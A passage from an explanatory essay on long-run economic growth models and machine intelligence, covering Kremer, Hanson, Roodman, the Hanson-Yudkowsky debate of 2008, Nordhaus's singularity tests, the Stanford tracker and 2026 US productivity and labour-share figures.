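| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking supports the model, but the numbers are much weaker evidence. The calculated density for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and the calculation needs a value of c more than six times the one from the population record. It is also extremely sensitive to c. A value 1 percent higher would make the Old World's population infinite before 1500. The four regions also differ in much besides size, including climate and the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

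### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson thought that growth had accelerated in a few jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models world output over two million years as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In his preferred version, one era can replace another abruptly or gradually.

| Era | Time for output to double | Date the era becomes dominant |
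| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to a very gradual change from farming to industry that would not reach its midpoint until 2020.

Hanson dated the next change by assuming that the industrial era would multiply output by about as much as an earlier era had. He estimated how fast the economy would then grow by assuming that growth would accelerate by about as much as in an earlier change. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, his paper on machines that can replace workers, gives the median projection from his 1998 work, which was that the world economy would change to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025.

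A doubling time of one to two years means annual growth of 41 to 100 percent. Hou (2026), writing for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. At 3.1 percent, output doubles about every 23 years, more slowly than it did when Hanson made the projection.

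The missed date does not refute Hanson's model, because the date was a median, which leaves an even chance of a later change, and he attached "large uncertainties" to it. His fitted curve has also missed on growth, whether or not a new era is coming. At the midpoint of a transition, the model's growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5 percent a year in 2020.

Hanson's other projections from the same period show how little the record constrains the date:

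- In June 1998, Hanson's announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a change within about 50 years, to a doubling time between one month and four years.
- Another essay from that month, Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a model of investment and put the change about a century and a half away.
- The May 2000 revision of his paper on growth eras gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably within a century.
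- A later version by Hanson gave a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

Even within the May 2000 revision, the possible dates range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version of the model and the earlier era used for comparison. There is no good way to choose among these dates with only two or three past changes as evidence.

Hanson checked his method on earlier data. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, a version of his model with four eras predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, and the actual rise was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it dated the midpoint of industrialisation to 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. The four-era result is impressive, but he chose the form of the model already knowing what had happened.

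Current growth figures are weak evidence about whether such a change is a few years away. In an example where a new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, growth that year rises by only 6 percent of its previous rate, for instance from 3.1 to 3.3 percent, which statisticians would hardly notice. But by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Roodman's random histories

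David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to continuous acceleration but added chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used gross world product, the output of the whole world, instead of population. Leaving out chance and a small term for depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. For any B above 0, output reaches infinity after 1/(B × current growth rate) years. In the population example above, B was 1 and growth started at 0.5 percent, which gives 200 years.

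Roodman added a random shock at every moment, and the effects of each shock carry forward. For instance, an epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that depends on that invention. He then found the parameters that made the estimates of world output since 10,000 BC most likely, and used them to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories.

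Roodman's preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that this would never happen was about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. All these figures assume that the equation is right, so they greatly understate the real uncertainty.

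Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing the next observation with the simulations. According to Open Philanthropy's account, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The equation also fails for income per person, which reaches infinity by 6600 BC in the median simulated history.

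World growth has recently fallen far short of a smooth path to infinity in 2047. With B at 0.55, that path implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019 and nearly 9 percent in 2026, almost three times the IMF's forecast.

The predicted date has also moved later as new data arrived. When Roodman used data only through 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. When he used another economist's estimates of ancient output, again with data only through 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

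Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves out something that matters at high growth rates, such as limited energy or the time inventions take to spread. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that long-run growth is less stable than standard models imply and could change sharply in either direction.

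### How much of the ancient record is data

Part of the evidence for accelerating output comes from assumptions about how economies grow. Roodman set income at a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and took later figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For years between Maddison's dates before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, income per person therefore falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Hanson's series similarly derives ancient incomes from population growth.

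The population figures are weak too. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found that a one-time change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. If growth changed only once, forecasters can't use the record to predict when it will change again.

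A 50 percent error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the acceleration before 1500. In Kremer's data, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average annual growth increases from 0.037 percent before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, growth would instead fall from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. One database that Roodman used lists an uncertainty of 75 percent either way for that year.

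Roodman tested how errors in the ancient data would affect his forecast by scaling the oldest figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates. The median date for the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this method shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it does not test what happens if the estimate for one date is wrong.

Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman agreed that the data are very poor and that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He pointed out that an explosion requires only a B above 0, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 does not rule it out. He added that a series of ever faster eras, like Hanson's, also suggests much faster growth to come. Even so, he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

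The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, accepted that the population data between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He still preferred a continuous model, because a model with separate eras needs more parameters and poorly fits the more reliable data since 1500. That is a reasonable argument against a model with three constant growth rates, but Roodman's continuous model also poorly fits growth since 1960.

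Kremer's theory also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In his more general model, population growth is proportional to p raised to the power λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ), where λ and φ are the exponents in the idea production function. With α = 2/3, λ = 1 and φ = −2 (roughly the estimate from recent American research), the power is zero and growth does not accelerate. If land's share of income, 1 − α, is 0.1 instead of 1/3, the power is 0.7 and population still reaches infinity. Garfinkel likewise found that the model may stop predicting an explosion when a key parameter is estimated from recent data.

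### Falling birth rates and machine workers

Kremer did not expect the acceleration to continue. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income per person gradually rises. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children as income rises further, and population growth slows. Birth rates did fall in this way, so more output no longer increases the population and, with it, the number of potential inventors.

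Machines that can do people's work, including research, could restore this feedback, because an economy can use its output to build more of them, much as it once used food to support more people. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large and adds 4 units to each input, bringing each to 6. Every input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If machines replaced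 workers, investment could again increase labour.

This reply makes faster growth more plausible, but it removes the reason to believe the dates forecast from historical output. The next acceleration would depend on when machines can replace people, and world output since prehistory contains no information about that. Even if the old feedback returned at once with B at 0.55, starting from growth of 3.1 percent, the explosion in Roodman's equation would be about 59 years away, in the mid-2080s. The new feedback could be far stronger than the old one because factories can make machines much faster than families can raise children, but estimating its strength requires a model of machine labour.

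## Hanson's growth model of machine intelligence and Yudkowsky's objection

Robin Hanson forecast the next growth era from the timing of earlier ones, and he also modelled the machine labour that could start it. In his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he added machines that can do people's jobs to a version of Solow's model and calculated that growth would rise from about 4 to 45 percent a year. Ten years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the model left out the most important possibility, machines that think faster or better than people. They were soon arguing about whether models that worked in the past help predict the effects of something so new.

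### How machine workers raise growth

Output in Hanson's model is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, which help workers but can't replace them, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human labour and the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people.

Firms buy machine workers once they are cheaper than people. A year's use of a computer costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses as computers get cheaper. If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent interest, a machine worker priced at $200,000 costs about $79,000 a year. A person who earns $60,000 a year is cheaper until the machine's price falls to about $151,000.

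Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years. At a constant interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output, at a rate g. The stock of computers grows 34.7 points faster than output because computers keep getting cheaper. In percent a year, this gives

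g = 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7)

The solution is 4.3 percent, so output doubles every 16 years.

Once machines can replace workers at a competitive price, firms can buy labour too, and its price falls as fast as that of computers. Labour then also grows 34.7 points faster than output, and the equation becomes

g = 1 + 0.5 × g + 0.27 × (g + 34.7)

The growth rate g is now 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months. Growth rises partly because falling computer prices affect much more of production, and partly because extra output pays for extra workers, which restores the feedback the world economy lost when richer people began having fewer children.

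Before the change, wages rise by 2.8 percent a year, in line with output per person. Afterwards, no firm will pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages halve every two years while the number of machine workers grows by about 80 percent a year. People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital. Wages could recover if customers insisted on human service in some jobs. If human labour kept an exponent of 0.05 for this reason, output would double every 27 months and wages would rise with it.

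In a more detailed version of the model, machines take over gradually, starting with the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage, but the change could still be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. Hanson calculated that machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, if output per person grew by 22 percent a year. Output per person would more than double, but people would do only a third as many of the jobs, so wages would fall by about a quarter. Computer prices would fall by three quarters. A person would then cost about three times as much as before relative to a computer, enough to offset the threefold difference in advantage.

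In Hanson's model, jobs complement one another, but the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Jones and Tonetti put it below 1, in which case the jobs that machines can't do would limit output much more.

### Small changes with large effects

Hanson called his estimates conservative because technology in this version improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. He thought that assuming diminishing returns to all inputs together probably also made the effects too small. His three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent, whereas in Solow's model it doubles output. When he raised each exponent by a fifth and lowered the growth of general technology to keep the same starting growth rate, the later doubling time fell from 18 months to less than 6. If the exponents added up to 1, growth would accelerate without limit. All three versions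 can match the same growth before machines replace workers.

The assumption about computer prices matters less. According to Baily and colleagues' figures for graphics chips, the price of computing halved about every 2.9 years between 2007 and 2024. At that pace, Hanson's formula gives growth of 32 percent instead of 45.

Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Each doubling of total past output raises general technology by 17 percent, and each doubling of total past computer production cuts the price of computers by 46 percent. He chose these figures to reproduce the original growth rate. The table shows what happens as machines take over part of labour's exponent of 0.25.

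| Exponent left to human labour | Doubling time with fixed technical progress | Doubling time with learning by doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 14.7 years | 7.9 years |
| 0.241 | 13.8 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 13.6 years | growth accelerates without limit |
| 0.20 | 8 years | growth accelerates without limit |
| 0 | 18 months | growth accelerates without limit |

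With learning by doing, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4 percent of labour's role. But this result is extremely sensitive to how fast computer makers learn. If each doubling of production cut prices slightly less (an exponent of 0.88 instead of 0.889), initial growth would be 3.7 percent instead of 4.3, which is just as believable, but the doubling time at a human exponent of 0.241 would be five years instead of 13 months. Nobody can measure the rate of learning that precisely, so this version of the model can show that an explosion is possible but can't be used to predict how close it is.

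### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon overpower everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have enormous effects. Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

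Much of the debate was about abstractions, which describe some features of a thing and ignore the rest. For example, a calculation of how hard a hammer strikes includes the hammer's length and the weight of its head, but not its colour. Similarly, a growth model includes a few totals for an economy and ignores almost everything else.

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that people invent abstractions far too easily and should first test them where evidence is plentiful. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He thought they could, but advised anyone with doubts to test them on questions that would soon be answered. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He preferred growth theory because hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking its models against data and against each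 other.

Hanson also looked for a past case of tools that improve tools. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led a team that built software to make its own work more productive, including writing better software. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If improving its own tools could let a small group progress faster than the rest of the world, Engelbart's team was an excellent candidate. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community before they work well.

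Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI, which might redesign the system that does its thinking. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not make anyone's brain larger or faster. Yudkowsky accepted that past experience is the best guide to familiar problems. People planning a software project, for instance, estimate its length better by asking how long similar projects took than by adding up the time for each step in their plan. But for something without close precedents, he wanted to reason about causes, even if this gave only rough conclusions such as "progress should speed up".

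Yudkowsky then asked Hanson which abstractions, tested before there were humans, could have predicted what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence. This is a serious limit on his rule, because a forecaster who uses only tested models may have none that covers the case. But Yudkowsky's alternative gives only a direction, which is of little use to an economist who needs a growth rate. Hanson also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series of growth eras would not continue roughly as before.

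### Recombined ideas and faster minds

Yudkowsky gave his main reply a day later, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He argued that several abstractions often fit past data equally well but can lead to completely different predictions about new conditions.

One of his examples was the economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory that people create new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats one of Weitzman's illustrations, in which Thomas Edison thought of a lighting network for homes by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. The number of possible combinations rises very quickly. Ten ideas form 120 groups of three, and 1,000 ideas form about 166 million. Before long, people have far more combinations than they can test, so the pace of progress depends on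 how many people are testing them.

Growth data can then support only the claim that there are more ideas than people to explore them, not that ideas combine in threes or that they combine at all. Suppose people have 1,000 ideas and can test 10,000 combinations a year. If useful ideas come from pairs, there are 499,500 to test, which would take about fifty years. If they come from groups of three, the supply lasts far longer, but progress could look the same for the first fifty years. If machines could test 10 million combinations a year, they would run out of pairs in 18 days, but groups of three would last them more than 16 years, ignoring any new ideas they add along the way.

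Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought growth theory was useless, or thought his own abstractions were just as good. That was a fair challenge, since finding a gap in one theory doesn't support another. Yudkowsky answered that he was not attacking growth theory itself, and that economists had built it to answer different questions.

Bazzichi and colleagues have since used recombination to study AI, and their results depend on details that Weitzman's theory leaves out. In their model, firms choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combining very different ideas fails more often but leads to larger advances. AI makes such combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm loses its market sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may therefore aim first for more radical innovations and later for more incremental ones. Knowledge growth may keep rising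 because innovations come more often, or it may rise and then fall.

In defending growth theory, Hanson cited his 1998 model as an early, crude example of the approach he favoured. Yudkowsky complained that the model, which only makes human-level labour cheaper, did not even mention minds faster than human ones. He also asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard equation before it, too, became untested. Hanson replied that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training.

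Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many workers can't do what the same workers could do with a hundred times as long, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. If a laboratory's researchers ran on chips, and the chips became a hundred times faster, it could run more researchers or run the same ones faster, and would choose whichever worked better. He concluded that the benefit must be at least as large as giving the same researchers a hundred times as long.

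In the idea production function, if researchers duplicate one another's work so much that λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as many ideas a year. The original group working a hundred times faster produces a hundred times as many, but only if experiments and equipment speed up too. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times faster only about doubles its pace. Extra researchers who can run their own experiments in parallel would then help more than faster ones. Yudkowsky was right that speed and numbers have different effects, but his minimum holds only for research that consists almost entirely of thinking.

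Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately. He was less willing to treat the number of models that contain a growth explosion as evidence that one is likely. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, he imagined a company that analyses many models of demand for its product and finds that sales either stay low or soar to billions. It tells investors that even a 0.1 percent chance of soaring sales justifies investing a million dollars. Investors should be sceptical, because very few such investments have returned billions. Yudkowsky answered that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, did grow that much, so no general law rules it out. Hanson had not claimed such a law. He had argued that the number of models with an explosion is weak evidence of how often explosions happen, an objection that applies equally to his own version with learning by doing.

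### The Lucas critique

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) grounded his objection in the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas explained why the Phillips curve, a relationship between unemployment and inflation, had broken down. Past data suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from years when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect higher inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the preferences, technology and constraints behind people's decisions, because these are more likely to stay the same.

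Yudkowsky applied the argument to Moore's law. Chips improved at a regular pace while human engineers designed them, so the pace may change if the designers change. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months, and the researchers then start running on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the researchers are twice as fast, and the one after that takes four and a half. Speed becomes infinite after 36 months, which is a Type II explosion. Yudkowsky did not believe the figure, but he thought any reasonable account of how people improve chips would imply faster progress once faster minds did the work.

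The evidence that chip research gets harder gives a rough check on this claim. If a fixed number of researchers think as fast as their chips allow, and λ is 1, the growth rate of chip technology is proportional to A^φ, so it rises over time if φ is above zero. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that φ is about 0.8 for chips, so from a starting rate of 35 percent a year the explosion would take about 3.6 years. Chips have become harder to improve, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of faster researchers. If φ were about −2, the estimate for the whole economy, growth would slow unless the number of researchers also rose.

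This calculation supports the direction of Yudkowsky's prediction for chips, but not its speed, because it leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build factories. Yudkowsky also notes that the speed at which processors carry out successive steps stopped following its old trend in 2004. Later chips have gained more from doing many calculations at once, which may help more with running many researchers than with making one think faster.

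The Lucas critique also applies to Hanson's main calculation, in which computer prices halve every two years whether people or machines design the computers. His version with learning by doing partly addresses the objection, because progress speeds up when the economy produces more. But he set the rate of learning in that version from a period when people did the learning, so that rate might change as well.

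Yudkowsky's second complaint about forecasting from past cases was that everyone chooses different ones. Hanson compared machine intelligence with the arrival of farming and industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law to computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Someone else compared machine intelligence with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. But Yudkowsky admitted that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error.

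Yudkowsky thought that extra computing power would achieve least if people used it to run more minds, more if they used it for faster or larger minds, and most if they used it for better-designed ones. Part of his evidence was that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work, although a human brain is only about four times as large. This is good evidence that numbers can't always replace quality, but much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could find better designs for itself.

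In reply to a draft, Hanson wrote that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he thought it negligible, because every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this, but argued that all the missing factors would speed up growth. That claim is too strong for the economy as a whole, because Hanson also left out the time needed to build machines and the possibility that jobs are harder to substitute for one another than his model assumes, and both omissions make his growth rate too high.

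In a later post, *Conflicting Abstractions*, Hanson described the dispute as a conflict between abstractions from economics and abstractions from computing. He thought such conflicts gave useful clues about what an abstraction had wrongly ignored, but that researchers had little reason to pursue them, because doing so meant studying a field their colleagues might not respect. He kept his original position, and repeats in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is their use of untested abstractions.

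### Scoring the predictions

About fifteen years after the debate, a reader reviewed its roughly 700 pages, including the later material, and scored the predictions that events had begun to confirm or refute.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first? | AI programs | Computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky |
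| Can different AI systems easily share knowledge and improvements? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Better algorithms | More computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than people think | Yes | Unclear |
| How many important insights are missing? | A few | Many, mostly small | Unclear |

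The reader gave Hanson a slight lead, but commenters disagreed with several of the scores. Some pointed out that developers can merge two neural networks by averaging their parameters only if the networks started training together, and that companies mostly train new systems from scratch. Both facts fit Yudkowsky's view better. Another commenter thought researchers in 2008 could have made rapid progress on the computers they had if they had known today's algorithms. Others argued that Hanson had expected AI to need separate engineering for many skills, so the success of general neural networks should have surprised him more than it surprised Yudkowsky.

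One commenter concluded that a prediction is too vague if people still argue about the result once it is known. The score is also of limited use for economics, because none of these questions is about how fast output will grow.

The AI of 2026 has settled some questions about how machine intelligence would develop. Brain emulations did not come first, and the leading systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing instead of a hand-built database. They also needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human one. Better algorithms may still make that possible, but developers did not build today's systems that way. Hanson's growth equations do not depend on brain emulation, since they treat all machines that can do a person's job alike.

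Yudkowsky was right that broad abilities would appear together in the same AI. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research as people do but could not learn many other jobs. General-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and help with experiments.

The same post contains an unusually clear test of his theory of self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought it possible, but unlikely, that researchers would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself much. He wrote that this would count against him to some degree, and it is close to what happened. He ruled out researchers then pushing the AI smoothly past the ability of a very smart human without it beginning a rapid explosion of self-improvement. That prediction is not yet settled, because AI has passed most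 experts on some kinds of mathematics and programming but is not better than very smart people at everything. It will become much easier to judge as AI does more of the work of AI research.

Hanson's prediction of 45 percent growth is also untested, because machines can't yet replace people cheaply in most jobs. But his model predicts some acceleration before they can. If machines took over a tenth of labour's exponent, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.225, steady growth would rise from 4.3 to 6.4 percent, even if technology improved no faster. Wages would also fall by a tenth relative to output per person. World output is still growing by only about 3 percent a year, but economists can't use that as evidence for or against the model without a separate measure of how much human labour machines have replaced.

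## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used six signs to check whether the US economy was approaching explosive growth. One was capital's share of income, a rough measure of how far machines have replaced workers. He defined the singularity as the time when output grows by more than 20 percent a year, and concluded that it was not near.

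### How information capital could take over

Nordhaus starts from Solow's model but puts all technical progress into information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. Output then grows at

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + h) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income and h is the rate at which capital improves. In Solow's formula α is constant. Here it depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. (Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, between tasks, is a different quantity.) If the elasticity is below one, capital's share shrinks and output per person eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve.

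If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises toward 100 percent. Output then becomes proportional to the effective amount of capital, so the same spending on machines produces more output every year. Part of this output becomes new capital, so capital also grows faster and the growth rate rises without limit (a Type I explosion).

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went "off the charts after about 70 years". By year 80, wages were rising by 200 percent a year, even though workers received a vanishing share of income.

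In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. The table shows a similar path, calculated from his equations for an economy that starts with a capital share of one third and growth of 5 percent.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% |
| 20 | 48% | 8% |
| 30 | 56% | 10% |
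| 40 | 65% | 13% |
| 50 | 74% | 18% |
| 60 | 83% | 26% |
| 70 | 91% | 42% |

The change takes decades because an elasticity of 1.25 is only slightly above one. At that value, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Effective capital per worker therefore has to grow about 33,000-fold for capital's share of income to rise from a third to 80 percent. It would have to grow only 64-fold at an elasticity of 2, but more than 8 billion-fold at 1.1.

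Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more on goods that rapidly get cheaper. This could raise growth at most to the rate of the fastest-improving industries, so it could not cause an explosion. US spending on 89 categories of goods and services since 1929 mostly moved the other way, toward categories whose prices fell least. He estimated that this shift reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

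### The results in 2017

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus's finding for the United States | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and the data can't show on which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
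| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from information technology | No broad rise in TFP growth in other industries | Negative |

The last test is for progress that statisticians might have missed. If computers improved faster than the official figures showed, the firms that bought them would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and TFP would accelerate in industries outside information technology. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration there through 2014.

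The two positive results were weak. Nordhaus's measure of capital's share includes everything that employers do not pay as compensation, such as depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. Some of the increase in that share may also come from housing or from errors in the data. Within information capital, the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen.

Nordhaus then extended both trends in a straight line. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital.

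The journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), reaches the same overall conclusion. It also lists six signs, but describes the last more broadly, as productivity growth that the national accounts leave out.

### The Stanford tracker

Erik Brynjolfsson, Philip Trammell and Connacher Murphy now update Nordhaus's tests every month on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). They kept the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, but dropped the elasticity and the hidden gains because both are hard to measure regularly.

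They also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it could move in either direction. Certain kinds of capital may multiply before output accelerates, which would raise the ratio. Later, each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower it. The direction is also ambiguous in Nordhaus's equations, where capital rises relative to output if a machine that is twice as good counts as two machines, but falls if capital is measured by what people spent on it.

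The tracker has 12 indicators. For each one, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level and simulates ordinary fluctuations around it. A reading above 80 percent of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95 percent counts as strong evidence. On July 1, 2026 the ratings were:

- **Strong:** capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business capital.
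- **Mild:** real interest rates, electricity generation, information equipment as a share of all equipment, and software as a share of software and research capital.
- **Neutral:** growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use, and two measures of how much of the price of a product ultimately goes to capital along its whole supply chain.

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of the 12 indicators were in the mild or strong groups, compared with the two or three that chance alone would put there if nothing had changed since 2010. But several of these six measure similar kinds of capital, so they are not independent evidence. Both indicators rated strong also continue trends that began long before generative AI. Because the lab deliberately holds the earlier trend flat, an indicator can reach the strong group without accelerating.

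The supply-chain measures are useful because they relate directly to the feedback in models of machine labour. If the whole price of electronics went to capital, machines would be making more machines with no human work at any stage. Capital's share of that price is flat or slightly falling.

Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects them to rise. His equations support the lab's view. In them, a unit of capital earns capital's share of income, α, times output per unit of capital, and both output per unit of capital and these earnings rise as the explosion approaches. The lab's rating of interest rates is fragile, however, because an earlier version of its page classed them as neutral with the same description of the evidence.

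### Productivity and labour's share in 2026

Official figures released since July are stronger. US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Single quarters are volatile, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the year to that quarter. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered to its long-run pace but is not unusually fast.

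TFP gives less reason to expect an explosion. It grew by 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25, up from 0.6 percent in 2007–19, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). But growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, while AI use was spreading. Labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent in 2025, and 0.9 percentage points of that came from more capital per hour of work. Measured TFP could understate AI's contribution because of the J-curve.

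Labour's share has fallen further, to 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

Capital's share by Nordhaus's definition is therefore about 47 percent in nonfarm business. If it rises by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80 percent in about 2096, almost the same date he calculated a decade ago. The record low in labour's share is consistent with his positive result, but that share can also fall because firms gain market power or wages lag behind prices.

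### Whether AI caused the faster growth

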